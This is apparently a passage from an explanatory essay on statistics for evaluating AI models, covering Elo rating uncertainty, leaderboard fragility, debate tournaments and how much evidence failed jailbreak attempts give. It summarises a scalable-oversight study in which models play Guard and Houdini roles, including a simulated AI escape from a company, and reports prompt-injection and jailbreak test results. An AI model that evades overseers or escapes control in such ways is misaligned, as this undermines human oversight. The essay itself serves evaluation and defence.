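For two contestants who play *n* contests against each other, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). Between near-equals, *p* is about one half and this becomes 2/√*n*. Multiplying by 174 converts it to Elo points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% range:

95% range for the gap ≈ ± 681/√*n* Elo points

The margin of error on the rating gap is ±68 points after 100 contests, ±22 after 1,000 and ±7 after 10,000. With the 783 contests needed to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power, it would be about ±24 points.

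Mismatches are less informative because their results are more predictable. When one side wins 91% of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for an even match, so it takes about three times as many contests to measure the gap as precisely. A developer therefore learns little about a strong debater's exact rating from its wins over weak ones.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that, in a large league, the standard error of a contestant's rating is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all its contests, where *p* is its probability of winning each one. This holds even if each contestant meets only a small share of the others. A contestant with 1,000 contests against near-equals therefore has a rating accurate to about ±22 points relative to the league average. The gap between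 two such contestants is accurate only to about ±30 points, because both ratings contain errors.

These formulas assume independent contests. *AmbiHTMLBench* avoids that assumption by bootstrapping whole document pages, each with all its comparisons. If one confusing page distorts several comparisons, they enter or leave the sample together, which widens the interval.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

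Suppose one debater has a rating of 1500 ± 20 and another 1530 ± 20, both with 95% intervals. The intervals run from 1480 to 1520 and from 1510 to 1550, so they overlap. If the two errors are independent, however, the 95% range for the difference is not ±40 but

± √(20² + 20²) = ± 28

The difference is therefore between about 2 and 58 points, which excludes zero. Adding the two ranges exaggerates the uncertainty because independent errors are rarely both at their limits. With these ranges, the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 28 points, but the intervals separate only when it exceeds 40. Requiring them to separate lowers the false-positive risk to about 0.6%.

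The errors may not be independent, though. If two debaters have only ever played each other and their average rating is fixed, overestimating one by 10 points means underestimating the other by 10. Ranges of ±20 then add up to ±40, so a 30-point difference is not significant. Fixing one reference model's rating has the opposite effect, because any error in measuring the reference shifts all the other ratings together. This shared error widens their intervals but cancels when two of them are compared. In general, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance (a measure of how the two errors move together). *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* uses this formula as part of a score for pairs of models. It is best to calculate an interval for the difference directly and ignore whether the separate intervals overlap.

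### Intervals for ranks

A contestant's rank depends on everyone's strength, so the uncertainty in a rank is harder to calculate. Gao and colleagues construct an interval for the rank of one contestant chosen in advance. They start with an ordinary 95% interval for its strength and somewhat wider intervals for its rivals, so that all the rivals' intervals are very likely to be correct at once. They then count the rivals whose intervals lie entirely above the contestant's (*n*₁) and entirely below it (*n*₂). With *n* contestants, the interval for its rank runs from *n*₁ + 1 to *n* − *n*₂.

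In a league of 100 where every rating has a standard error of 10 points, the chosen contestant's range is ±20 points. The rivals' standard errors are multiplied by slightly more than √(2 ln 100), or 3.03, so their ranges are about ±30 points. A rival therefore counts as better or worse only if its rating differs from the contestant's by more than about 50 points. If 4 rivals are that far above and 85 are that far below, the contestant's rank is between 5th and 15th.

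The guarantee is for large leagues and applies to a contestant named beforehand. It doesn't cover whoever finishes first, since a contestant near the top is there partly because its errors were favourable. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) offers an alternative that can cover every model's rank at once. The method tests each pair in both directions (90 tests for ten models) and limits the risk of even one false positive. If five of the ten models are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, its rank is 6th or 7th. The method also benefits from pairing because it compares models on the same questions.

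The public leaderboards use a simpler rule. LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each score. It then reports a "rank spread" for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow, and calls two models tied if their spreads overlap. The debaters rated 1500 ± 20 and 1530 ± 20 would both have a spread of 1st to 2nd, so they would count as tied even though the difference between them may well be significant. The rule is too cautious for a single pair chosen in advance. It is less cautious than it looks over a whole leaderboard, because the 95% applies to each interval separately and, among many models, a few intervals will probably miss the true score.

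### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues found that someone would have to delete only two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) to change the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model. The refit confirms that a reported change is real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would produce the same change.

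Upsets have the most influence because the fit sets each model's strength so that its expected wins equal its actual wins. If a model lost a contest it had a 95% chance of winning, deleting that contest removes 0.95 expected wins and no actual wins, so the model's estimated strength must rise to make the totals equal again. Deleting a loss to an equally strong model removes only 0.5 expected wins. But for a model with 5,000 contests in which *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.2, deleting two such upsets raises the rating by only about a third of an Elo point, while the rating's 95% range is about ±11 points. Two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were almost level.

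Other datasets were less sensitive, but the share was often still small:

| Contests | Deletions that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Website-building contests, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

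Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because the benchmark has carefully designed questions and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but they also find that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close, so a wider gap between MT-Bench's top two models would have the same effect. Careless voting is hardly a problem in basketball, yet deleting 17 games still changed the leader.

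Deleting votes shows how much the conclusion depends on the few most influential results in the sample. This fragility differs from sampling error, the variation between random samples that a confidence interval reflects. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed the underlying method in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They show that ordinary standard errors do not capture this dependence and that it can persist as the sample grows, even when the statistical model is correct.

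If A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 contests, deleting 201 of A's wins, about 2% of all contests, puts B ahead. If A wins 510,000 of a million, the evidence that A is better is overwhelming, but deleting just over 20,000 of those wins, again about 2% of all contests, still puts B ahead. The share of contests that must be deleted to reverse the ranking depends on how narrowly A wins, not on how certain it is that A is better, so a small share does not by itself prove that the ranking is wrong.

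Ordinary sampling error was enough to leave first place on Chatbot Arena undecided. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 runs, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of them. Deleting 1% at random should move the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. If the same runner-up took over each time, a change in 23% of runs implies a lead of about 0.07 standard errors, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. With no other information, the chance that the leader was the better model was about 53%.

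Reporting intervals instead of exact positions makes the ranking less sensitive to deleted votes, but doesn't remove the problem. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models by whether their intervals overlapped, they had to delete 29 votes instead of two to change the group in first place on Chatbot Arena, which is still only 0.05% of the votes. Any rule with a sharp boundary, such as whether two intervals overlap, will be sensitive to small changes when a model is close to the boundary.

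In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), senior researcher Tamara Broderick says many of the influential votes may have been mistakes, such as misplaced clicks, though nobody can know what the voters were thinking. Her team recommends asking voters how confident they are and having mediators check their answers. Both ideas could reduce noise, but deleting the suspicious votes would be a bad remedy. Because performances overlap, a model with a 95% chance of winning should still lose one contest in twenty, so a long record should contain many upsets. Deleting only the surprising losses would inflate the ratings of strong models.

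It makes more sense to treat the two leaders as tied. Confirming a gap of one Elo point would take about 950,000 direct contests (with 80% power in a two-sided test), because the better model would win only 50.14% of them.

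## When does a single strength score mislead?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each contestant one number and assumes that the number applies against every opponent, on every question and in every role. If this assumption is false, running more contests makes the number more precise but no more useful.

### Cycles

Any ranking assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This property is called weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, since the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

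Suppose three contestants are related like rock, paper and scissors: A beats B in 70 of 100 debates, B beats C in 70 of 100, and C beats A in 70 of 100. Each has won 100 of 200 debates, and since the fit depends only on total wins, all three get the same score. The model therefore predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the actual split is 70 to 30. Running ten thousand debates per pair would narrow the intervals around the scores but would not correct the predictions.

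A tester can catch this by adding up the log-odds around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). Under the Bradley-Terry model the sum is zero, because each strength is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is 3 × 0.85, or 2.54, with a standard error of 0.38, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the three win rates were 60%, about 66 debates per pair would be enough to detect the misfit with 80% power. Confirming the direction of each of the three results would take 194 debates per pair.

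Results can also be partly cyclic. *Can LLMs Rank?*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, describes the Hodge decomposition, which separates the part of the results that a ranking can explain from the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A and C split their debates evenly. The log-odds around the loop add up to 1.69, so each pairing has a cyclic part of 0.56. Removing it leaves A 0.28 above B and B 0.28 above C. The scores therefore put A about 98 Elo points above C, although the two split their debates evenly. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) includes both parts in the ranking model.

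Small samples can show cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) even where none exist. If three contestants are equal and each pair plays an odd number of contests, two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise winners are cycles, so a quarter of such trios will look cyclic on average. Eight equal contestants form 56 trios, of which 14 will look cyclic on average. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight AI models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies among them, and the full results contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles each, while samples of the original size contained 0.047 on average.

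Cycles can come from the judge as well as from the contestants. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two AI judges compare the answers that sets of three models gave to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared. This is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picked at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), other studies also find that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

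These cycles mostly disappeared in the averages. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under a single strength score, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

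That matters to anyone who tests every model against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the fixed opponent each time, and only a fifth of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Some of the changes must be swaps between models of nearly equal strength. Still, when they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, the ranking moved somewhat closer to the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes (the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%).

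Debates between AI models have shown little sign of cycles so far. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) had eleven models debate 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer and the other proposed an alternative, then they swapped roles. Each of the 55 pairs debated 100 times, and the results contained one marginal violation of transitivity. A second tournament, with five models and 448 graduate-level science questions, had none.

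Cao and Zhao take this consistency as a sign that debates capture real differences in reasoning, but it is weak evidence because a judge who always preferred the longer argument would also produce a ranking without cycles.

A single strength score can also predict win rates badly when the ranking has no cycles. In the science tournament, Llama 4 Scout beat Llama 3.1 8B in 78% of debates, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Phi-4 Multimodal in 83%. Multiplying the odds gives Llama 4 Scout a 95% chance against Phi-4 Multimodal, but it won only 87%. With nearly 900 debates per pair, that gap is too large to be luck. It may arise because each win rate averages over easy and hard questions and over two different roles.

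### When strength depends on the question

Suppose A is slightly better than B on most questions and much worse on a few. On 80% of questions A's log-odds of winning are +0.5, so it wins 62% of the time. On the other 20% they are −2.5, and it wins 8% of the time. Overall,

A's win rate = 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.076 = 51.3%

A's average log-odds = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = −0.1

A single Bradley-Terry score uses only A's overall win rate of 51.3%, which puts A about 9 Elo points ahead. A is 17 points behind by average log-odds. Both figures are correct. The win rate is the one to use for betting on the next debate, but someone who cares how much better each debater is, and not just how often it wins, has reason to prefer B. The win rate also depends on the mix of questions. If the second kind made up 25% of questions instead of 20%, A would win only 48.6% of debates.

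Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what it takes to rank AI models by the second standard. In their setup, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each model on each task. When a user compares two models, the log-odds of preferring one are proportional to the difference in utility. They aim to rank the models by average utility across all users and tasks. A context is one user paired with one task, and they ask how many times the same comparison must be repeated within a context.

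One comparison per context may not be enough, however many users take part. In the example above, A's average log-odds are −0.1. In a second population, where A has a 51.3% chance of winning in every context, they are +0.05. If each context supplies only one vote, both populations produce the same data, independent votes of which 51.3% go to A.

Repeating each comparison separates these two populations: A wins both of two comparisons in 31% of contexts in the first population and 26% in the second. But for any fixed number of repeats, other pairs of populations produce the same distribution of results and still rank the models differently. More repeats still help, because the average utilities in such populations must get closer together as the number of repeats grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per context grows as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average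 utility between two models, and that no method can do better. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the repeats needed.

The obvious method is to estimate the utility difference in each context, keep the estimate within the possible range, and average over contexts. This does much worse because it needs repeats in proportion to 1/Δ², so a gap ten times smaller requires 100 times as many. If the true difference is at the maximum, errors can only lower the estimate, and averaging over more contexts doesn't remove a bias they all share.

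One of the better methods replaces the usual log-odds estimate, log(wins/losses), with a difference of two sums:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses)

This estimate is 2.08 − 1, or 1.08, for four wins and one loss, and 2.28 for five wins and no losses, where the usual estimate would be infinite. In the example with a true average of −0.1, it averages +0.013 with five repeats per question and −0.013 with seven, so five repeats would still put the wrong debater ahead, even with unlimited questions.

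Another method draws the number of repeats at random for each context, so that most contexts get one or two and a few get many. It gives the long runs extra weight to make up for their rarity. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context on average. As Δ shrinks, the maximum number of repeats per context still has to grow with log(1/Δ), and the number of contexts roughly as 1/Δ².

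Public leaderboards rarely collect such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that one early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. For their test on Arena data, they simulated the repeated votes using scores fitted separately to 30 groups of prompts. The obvious method needed many more repeats when they chose a difficult mix of prompts, while the other three methods were hardly affected.

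The theory also assumes that repeated votes in a context are independent, but a person asked the same question twice will probably remember the first answer. AI debates fit this assumption better because the same two debaters can argue a question again from scratch. Log-odds also measure how consistently a judge prefers one side, which may not match how much the difference matters. A judge may always prefer the answer without the spelling mistake but hardly care about the mistake. For most purposes it is simpler to report a separate score for each kind of question and let readers weight the scores by the questions they expect to face.

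### When strength depends on the role

A model that argues well may judge badly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) therefore gives each model two Elo scores, one for overseeing (the "Guard" role) and one for opposing oversight (the "Houdini" role). It fits these scores to the results of matches between Guards and Houdinis in four games. In debate, the judge is the Guard and wins by picking the correct side. In the other three games, the Guard tries to find a hidden flaw in a program, expose a secret enemy in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. The paper also compares both scores with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability.

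In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models scored higher as judges, but their scores as debaters stayed flat. The same was roughly true of two other question sets, while on the fourth, BoolQ, both scores were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues call these results promising because they suggest that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters.

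That reading is too hopeful, because the Houdini role in debate covers both the honest and the dishonest debater. A more capable model strengthens both cases, and the two improvements can cancel. The flat score shows that judges did about equally well with weak and strong pairs of debaters, but not how they would do with a strong dishonest debater facing a weak honest one. The debates also used only 20 questions from each set. If a judge is right on 15 of 20, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 53% to 89%, and adding more debaters on the same 20 questions does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

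In the simulated escape, each pair of models played 50 games. If the two sides win about equally often, 50 games give a margin of error of ±14 percentage points on the win rate, or ±96 Elo points on the gap between that Guard and that Houdini. That is enough to detect a 70% win rate with 80% power, but detecting a 60% win rate would take 194 games. The scores are more precise because they pool results across opponents. With 13 models, each Guard played 650 games, which gives a margin of about ±27 Elo points if the games were close, and more if they were one-sided.

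Even a score for one role can combine different skills. In the game with hidden flaws, more capable Houdinis scored higher because they produced working flaws more often. Among the flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape detection, so the higher scores were not evidence of greater skill at deception.

Scores from different games aren't comparable either. Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 Elo points more capable than the first overseer and intermediate models can oversee one another in a chain. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. As the researchers point out, a debate judge who guesses is right half of the time, so the higher estimate doesn't by itself show that debate is safer. The models they tested spanned only 274 points of general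 ability, so all four estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data.

### When skill is mixed with truth

Debates with known answers have a role that matters more than speaking first or second, namely which side has the truth. Adding a term for it to the model gives

log-odds that A wins = skill difference + truth advantage, if A defends the true answer

log-odds that A wins = skill difference − truth advantage, if A defends the false answer

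Suppose the skill difference is 1.0 in A's favour (174 Elo points) and the truth advantage is 0.5 (87 points).

| A defends | A's log-odds | A wins | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 1.5 | 82% | 82% |
| The false answer | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

Defending the truth helps a debater in every one of these debates, but A still wins 62% of the time when defending a falsehood. The judge is therefore right only 38% of the time when the weaker debater has the truth. This is not visible in the average over both assignments, which is 60%, slightly below the 62% expected with two equal debaters.

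An upset is also better evidence for the winning answer than a win by the favourite. The favourite, A, wins 82% of debates with the true answer and 62% with the false one, so a win by A has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. B wins 38% and 18%, so a win by B has a ratio of 2.1.

If A always defended the true answer, the results would show only the sum of the two terms. A win rate of 82% fits either a skill difference of 1.5 with no truth advantage or equal skill with a truth advantage of 1.5, and more debates would not distinguish between them. If the debaters also swap sides, both terms can be estimated. Half the sum of A's two log-odds is the skill difference, (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, and half their difference is the truth advantage, (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. With 100 debates on each side, both estimates have a 95% margin of about ±0.32.

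Cao and Zhao's tournament provides real debates for this calculation. Against DeepSeek V3, the small model Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of debates when it defended the official answer and 12% when it attacked it. The log-odds are −1.27 and −1.99, so the skill difference is −1.63 and the truth advantage is 0.36. Each role had only 50 debates, so both estimates have a margin of error of about ±0.54. DeepSeek V3 is clearly the stronger debater, but these results alone can't establish that having the right answer helped.

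The rules may also have inflated the truth advantage, because a debate with no clear winner after five rounds went to the defender of the official answer. The same default applied when Mistral 7B judged four debaters and repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format. Because the debaters swapped sides, they finished with nearly equal totals of 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Someone who saw only those totals would conclude that the debaters were equally strong and miss the judge's failure, even though the other six judges all ranked the debaters in the same order.

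Cao and Zhao also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its exam accuracy from 50% to 82%. Its overall win rate against DeepSeek V3 barely changed, from 17% to 16%, but it won more often than before as defender (26%) and less often as attacker (6%). They see a substantial drop in its ability to question an answer. Such a drop would make sense if the model had memorised answers without understanding them, but its wins as attacker fell from six to three, which could easily be luck.

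The advantage of arguing for the truth may differ between debaters, but the truth term treats it as the same for all of them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* examined the related advantage of arguing for what one believes, using questions of opinion with no agreed answer. The researchers rated each of four models as two contestants, one when it argued for its earlier stated view and one when it argued against it. Every model rated higher when arguing for its own view, but by different amounts. In debates where the speakers took turns, OpenAI's o3 was 102 Elo points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but their ratings were almost identical when both argued for their own views. Most of o3's lead came from how much worse Claude did when it had to argue against its beliefs.

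The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, strongly favoured certain stances, so the result may not show that sincerity makes a debater more persuasive, though the researchers read it as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In debates where both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, each question received 24 verdicts, with different debaters and with sides and order swapped, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same stance. Random verdicts would give about 58%. If every question were alike, 84.5% would correspond to an advantage of nearly 300 Elo points for the favoured stance, more than the 199 points between the best and worst debaters.

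If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often with their own views even if sincerity made no difference. This explanation fits another result, in which a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments by the same debater and rated those against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could ask the judge for its opinion before each debate and look at the questions where it disagrees with the debater. If debaters still did better with their own views on those questions, sincerity would be the more likely reason.

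## How many failed attacks are evidence that a system is safe?

One reproduced success proves that a system can fail, but not how often. It could be a one-in-a-million accident or something that one in three attackers would manage. Failed attacks don't give the failure rate either, and no number of them can prove that the system will never fail, because a run of failed attacks is consistent with any failure rate low enough to make such a run plausible.

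Testers have to check a reported success before it counts as proof. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful attacks on one system. Most were refusals that the automatic scorer had flagged because they quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. If 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts contain 10 successes, of which the scorer flags 9, and 990 harmless responses, of which it flags 297. Only 9 of the 306 flagged responses, about 3%, are real successes.

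*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success judged again. The second judging removes false alarms, but it cannot find successes that the first scorer missed, and those misses make a system look safer than it is.

### The rule of three

A clean result, meaning no successes in *n* attempts, does put an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

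(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The same calculation gave a lower limit for an unbeaten debater, but here it gives an upper limit on the failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a system fails on none of them, the upper limit is 0.57%, or one in 174.

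The limit is the highest success rate that the test has not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A single success in *n* attempts raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.91% for 520 prompts. Missed successes raise it too. If the scorer catches only 60% of real successes and detects none in 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57% divided by 0.6, or 0.96%.

When none of *n* attacks succeeds, a two-sided 95% interval has an upper end of about 3.7/*n*, which is higher than the one-sided 95% limit. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) gives a one-sided limit of about 7% for 0 successes in 40 attempts and a two-sided limit of 2.60% for 0 in 140. The one-sided limit for the second result would be 2.1%. Both conventions are legitimate, but limits can be compared directly only if they use the same one.

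Some common methods for estimating uncertainty give misleading results when no attack succeeds. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is zero when the observed success rate *p* is zero. The bootstrap also gives zero, since every sample drawn from 520 failures contains only failures. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, cautions that such a zero-width interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

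### Clean results from flawed systems

The same formula gives the chance that a system with a real problem passes. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance that 520 attempts all fail is 0.999^520, or 59%, so the test will miss the problem more often than not. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 attempts, and getting it below 1% takes 4,603. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 attempts.

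| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 27% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 37% |

The row for 129 attempts comes from a real test. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, acting as a browser agent, succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. That is a good result, but a model that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have a 27% chance of achieving it.

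Whether a success rate of 0.1% matters depends on how often people attack. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success. A clean AdvBench run is consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%, which would give an attacker a 68% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts.

Larger tests are often affordable. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, one episode of a model operating a browser took 30 to 60 seconds and cost $0.10 to $0.50. At those prices, 3,000 episodes would cost $300 to $1,500. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 episodes and up to $150,000, and the attempts would still have to differ enough to count as independent.

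These limits apply only to the kind of attempt the testers made. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 using instructions hidden in material the model reads failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack's success rate in that environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

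Kaur compared AdvBench and a second set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries, which shows that they don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

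An upper limit leaves open how much more confident anyone should be. For that, Kaur applies the likelihood ratio to two hypotheses about a system, one with an elevated rate of harmful responses and one with an acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = ((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^*n*

The ratio is below 1 because a clean result favours the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the ratio after 520 prompts is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Starting from even odds, this lowers the probability that the rate is elevated from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%, so the same clean result is strong evidence about a common fault but very weak evidence about a rare one.

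Setting the ratio to the desired value and solving for *n* gives the number of prompts needed. In this table, the acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The last column applies to someone who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. About half as many prompts would be enough if the acceptable hypothesis were that the system never fails.

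Kaur also considers a budget of at most 100,000 prompts. With that limit, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, laboratories should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets. That seems right, at least for fixed lists of prompts.

Kaur also finds that, in a comparison of harmful-response rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response, measured on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A system would produce 5.2 harmful responses on average at the 1% rate and 2.6 at the 0.5% rate, so a single one is fewer than expected at either rate. Kaur's formula implies that a single harmful response counts against the system only if the higher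 of the two rates is below about 0.27%, and outweighs a clean result only if that rate is below 0.13%. One successful attack can therefore prove that a failure is possible and, in a large enough test, also suggest that it is uncommon.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that there are few published estimates of harm rates. Kaur assumed the rates above, using the same ones for every test suite, and did not measure them on a particular system. A laboratory can therefore use the table to find how large a test it would need for a suspected rate, but not to find which row applies to its own system.

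### Skilled attackers, and what counts as one attempt

A fixed list of prompts is a weak test because most prompts fail against acceptable and unsafe systems alike. An expert who adapts to the system's answers may break an unsafe system most of the time. Kaur's formula covers this case if its two rates are the probabilities that the expert's whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. The rates here are illustrative.

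| Procedure | Succeeds against an unsafe system | Succeeds against an acceptable one | Likelihood ratio if every trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% each | 0.05% each | 0.77 |
| 1 expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5 expert campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One failed campaign of the first kind cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 failed fixed prompts would. Five failed campaigns by attackers who break nearly every system together cut the odds slightly less. If attackers break safe and unsafe systems equally often, no number of failures is evidence of safety. An attack team's high success rate is therefore little reason to treat its failures as evidence of safety unless the team also reports how often it breaks systems known to be safe.

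A single campaign can be a strong test, but it counts as only one trial. Kaur insists that this holds even when an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last answer, and *Cortex* uses the same rule for its own attack tests. The messages are not independent, and the attacker would not have sent most of them if earlier ones had worked. A second trial starts from scratch with a different attacker or, if the attacker is automated, a new random seed.

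Suppose three experts each send 100 messages and none succeeds. Counting messages gives 0 successes in 300 and an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. Counting each expert's messages as one campaign gives 0 in 3 and an upper limit of 63%. What matters is how often an expert with 100 messages would get through, so the 63% limit is the valid one. Anthropic states in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it has not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets past the safeguards with the most serious consequences. A statement like that could rest on three campaigns or three hundred, so readers can't infer a limit from it unless they know how many campaigns there were and who ran them.

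Even with fixed prompts, it can be unclear what to count. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the testers had sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in total. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%, and the published numbers don't allow a narrower range. Prompts written from the same template raise a similar problem because they tend to fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

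### Testing the test on a system known to be bad

The table of campaigns assumed a 90% success rate against an unsafe system. In practice, evaluators have to measure this rate by running the same procedure on a system known to have the fault. Experimenters call this a positive control. Without one, a series of failed attacks could mean that the system is safe, that the attackers were unskilled or that the scorer was broken. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults in them.

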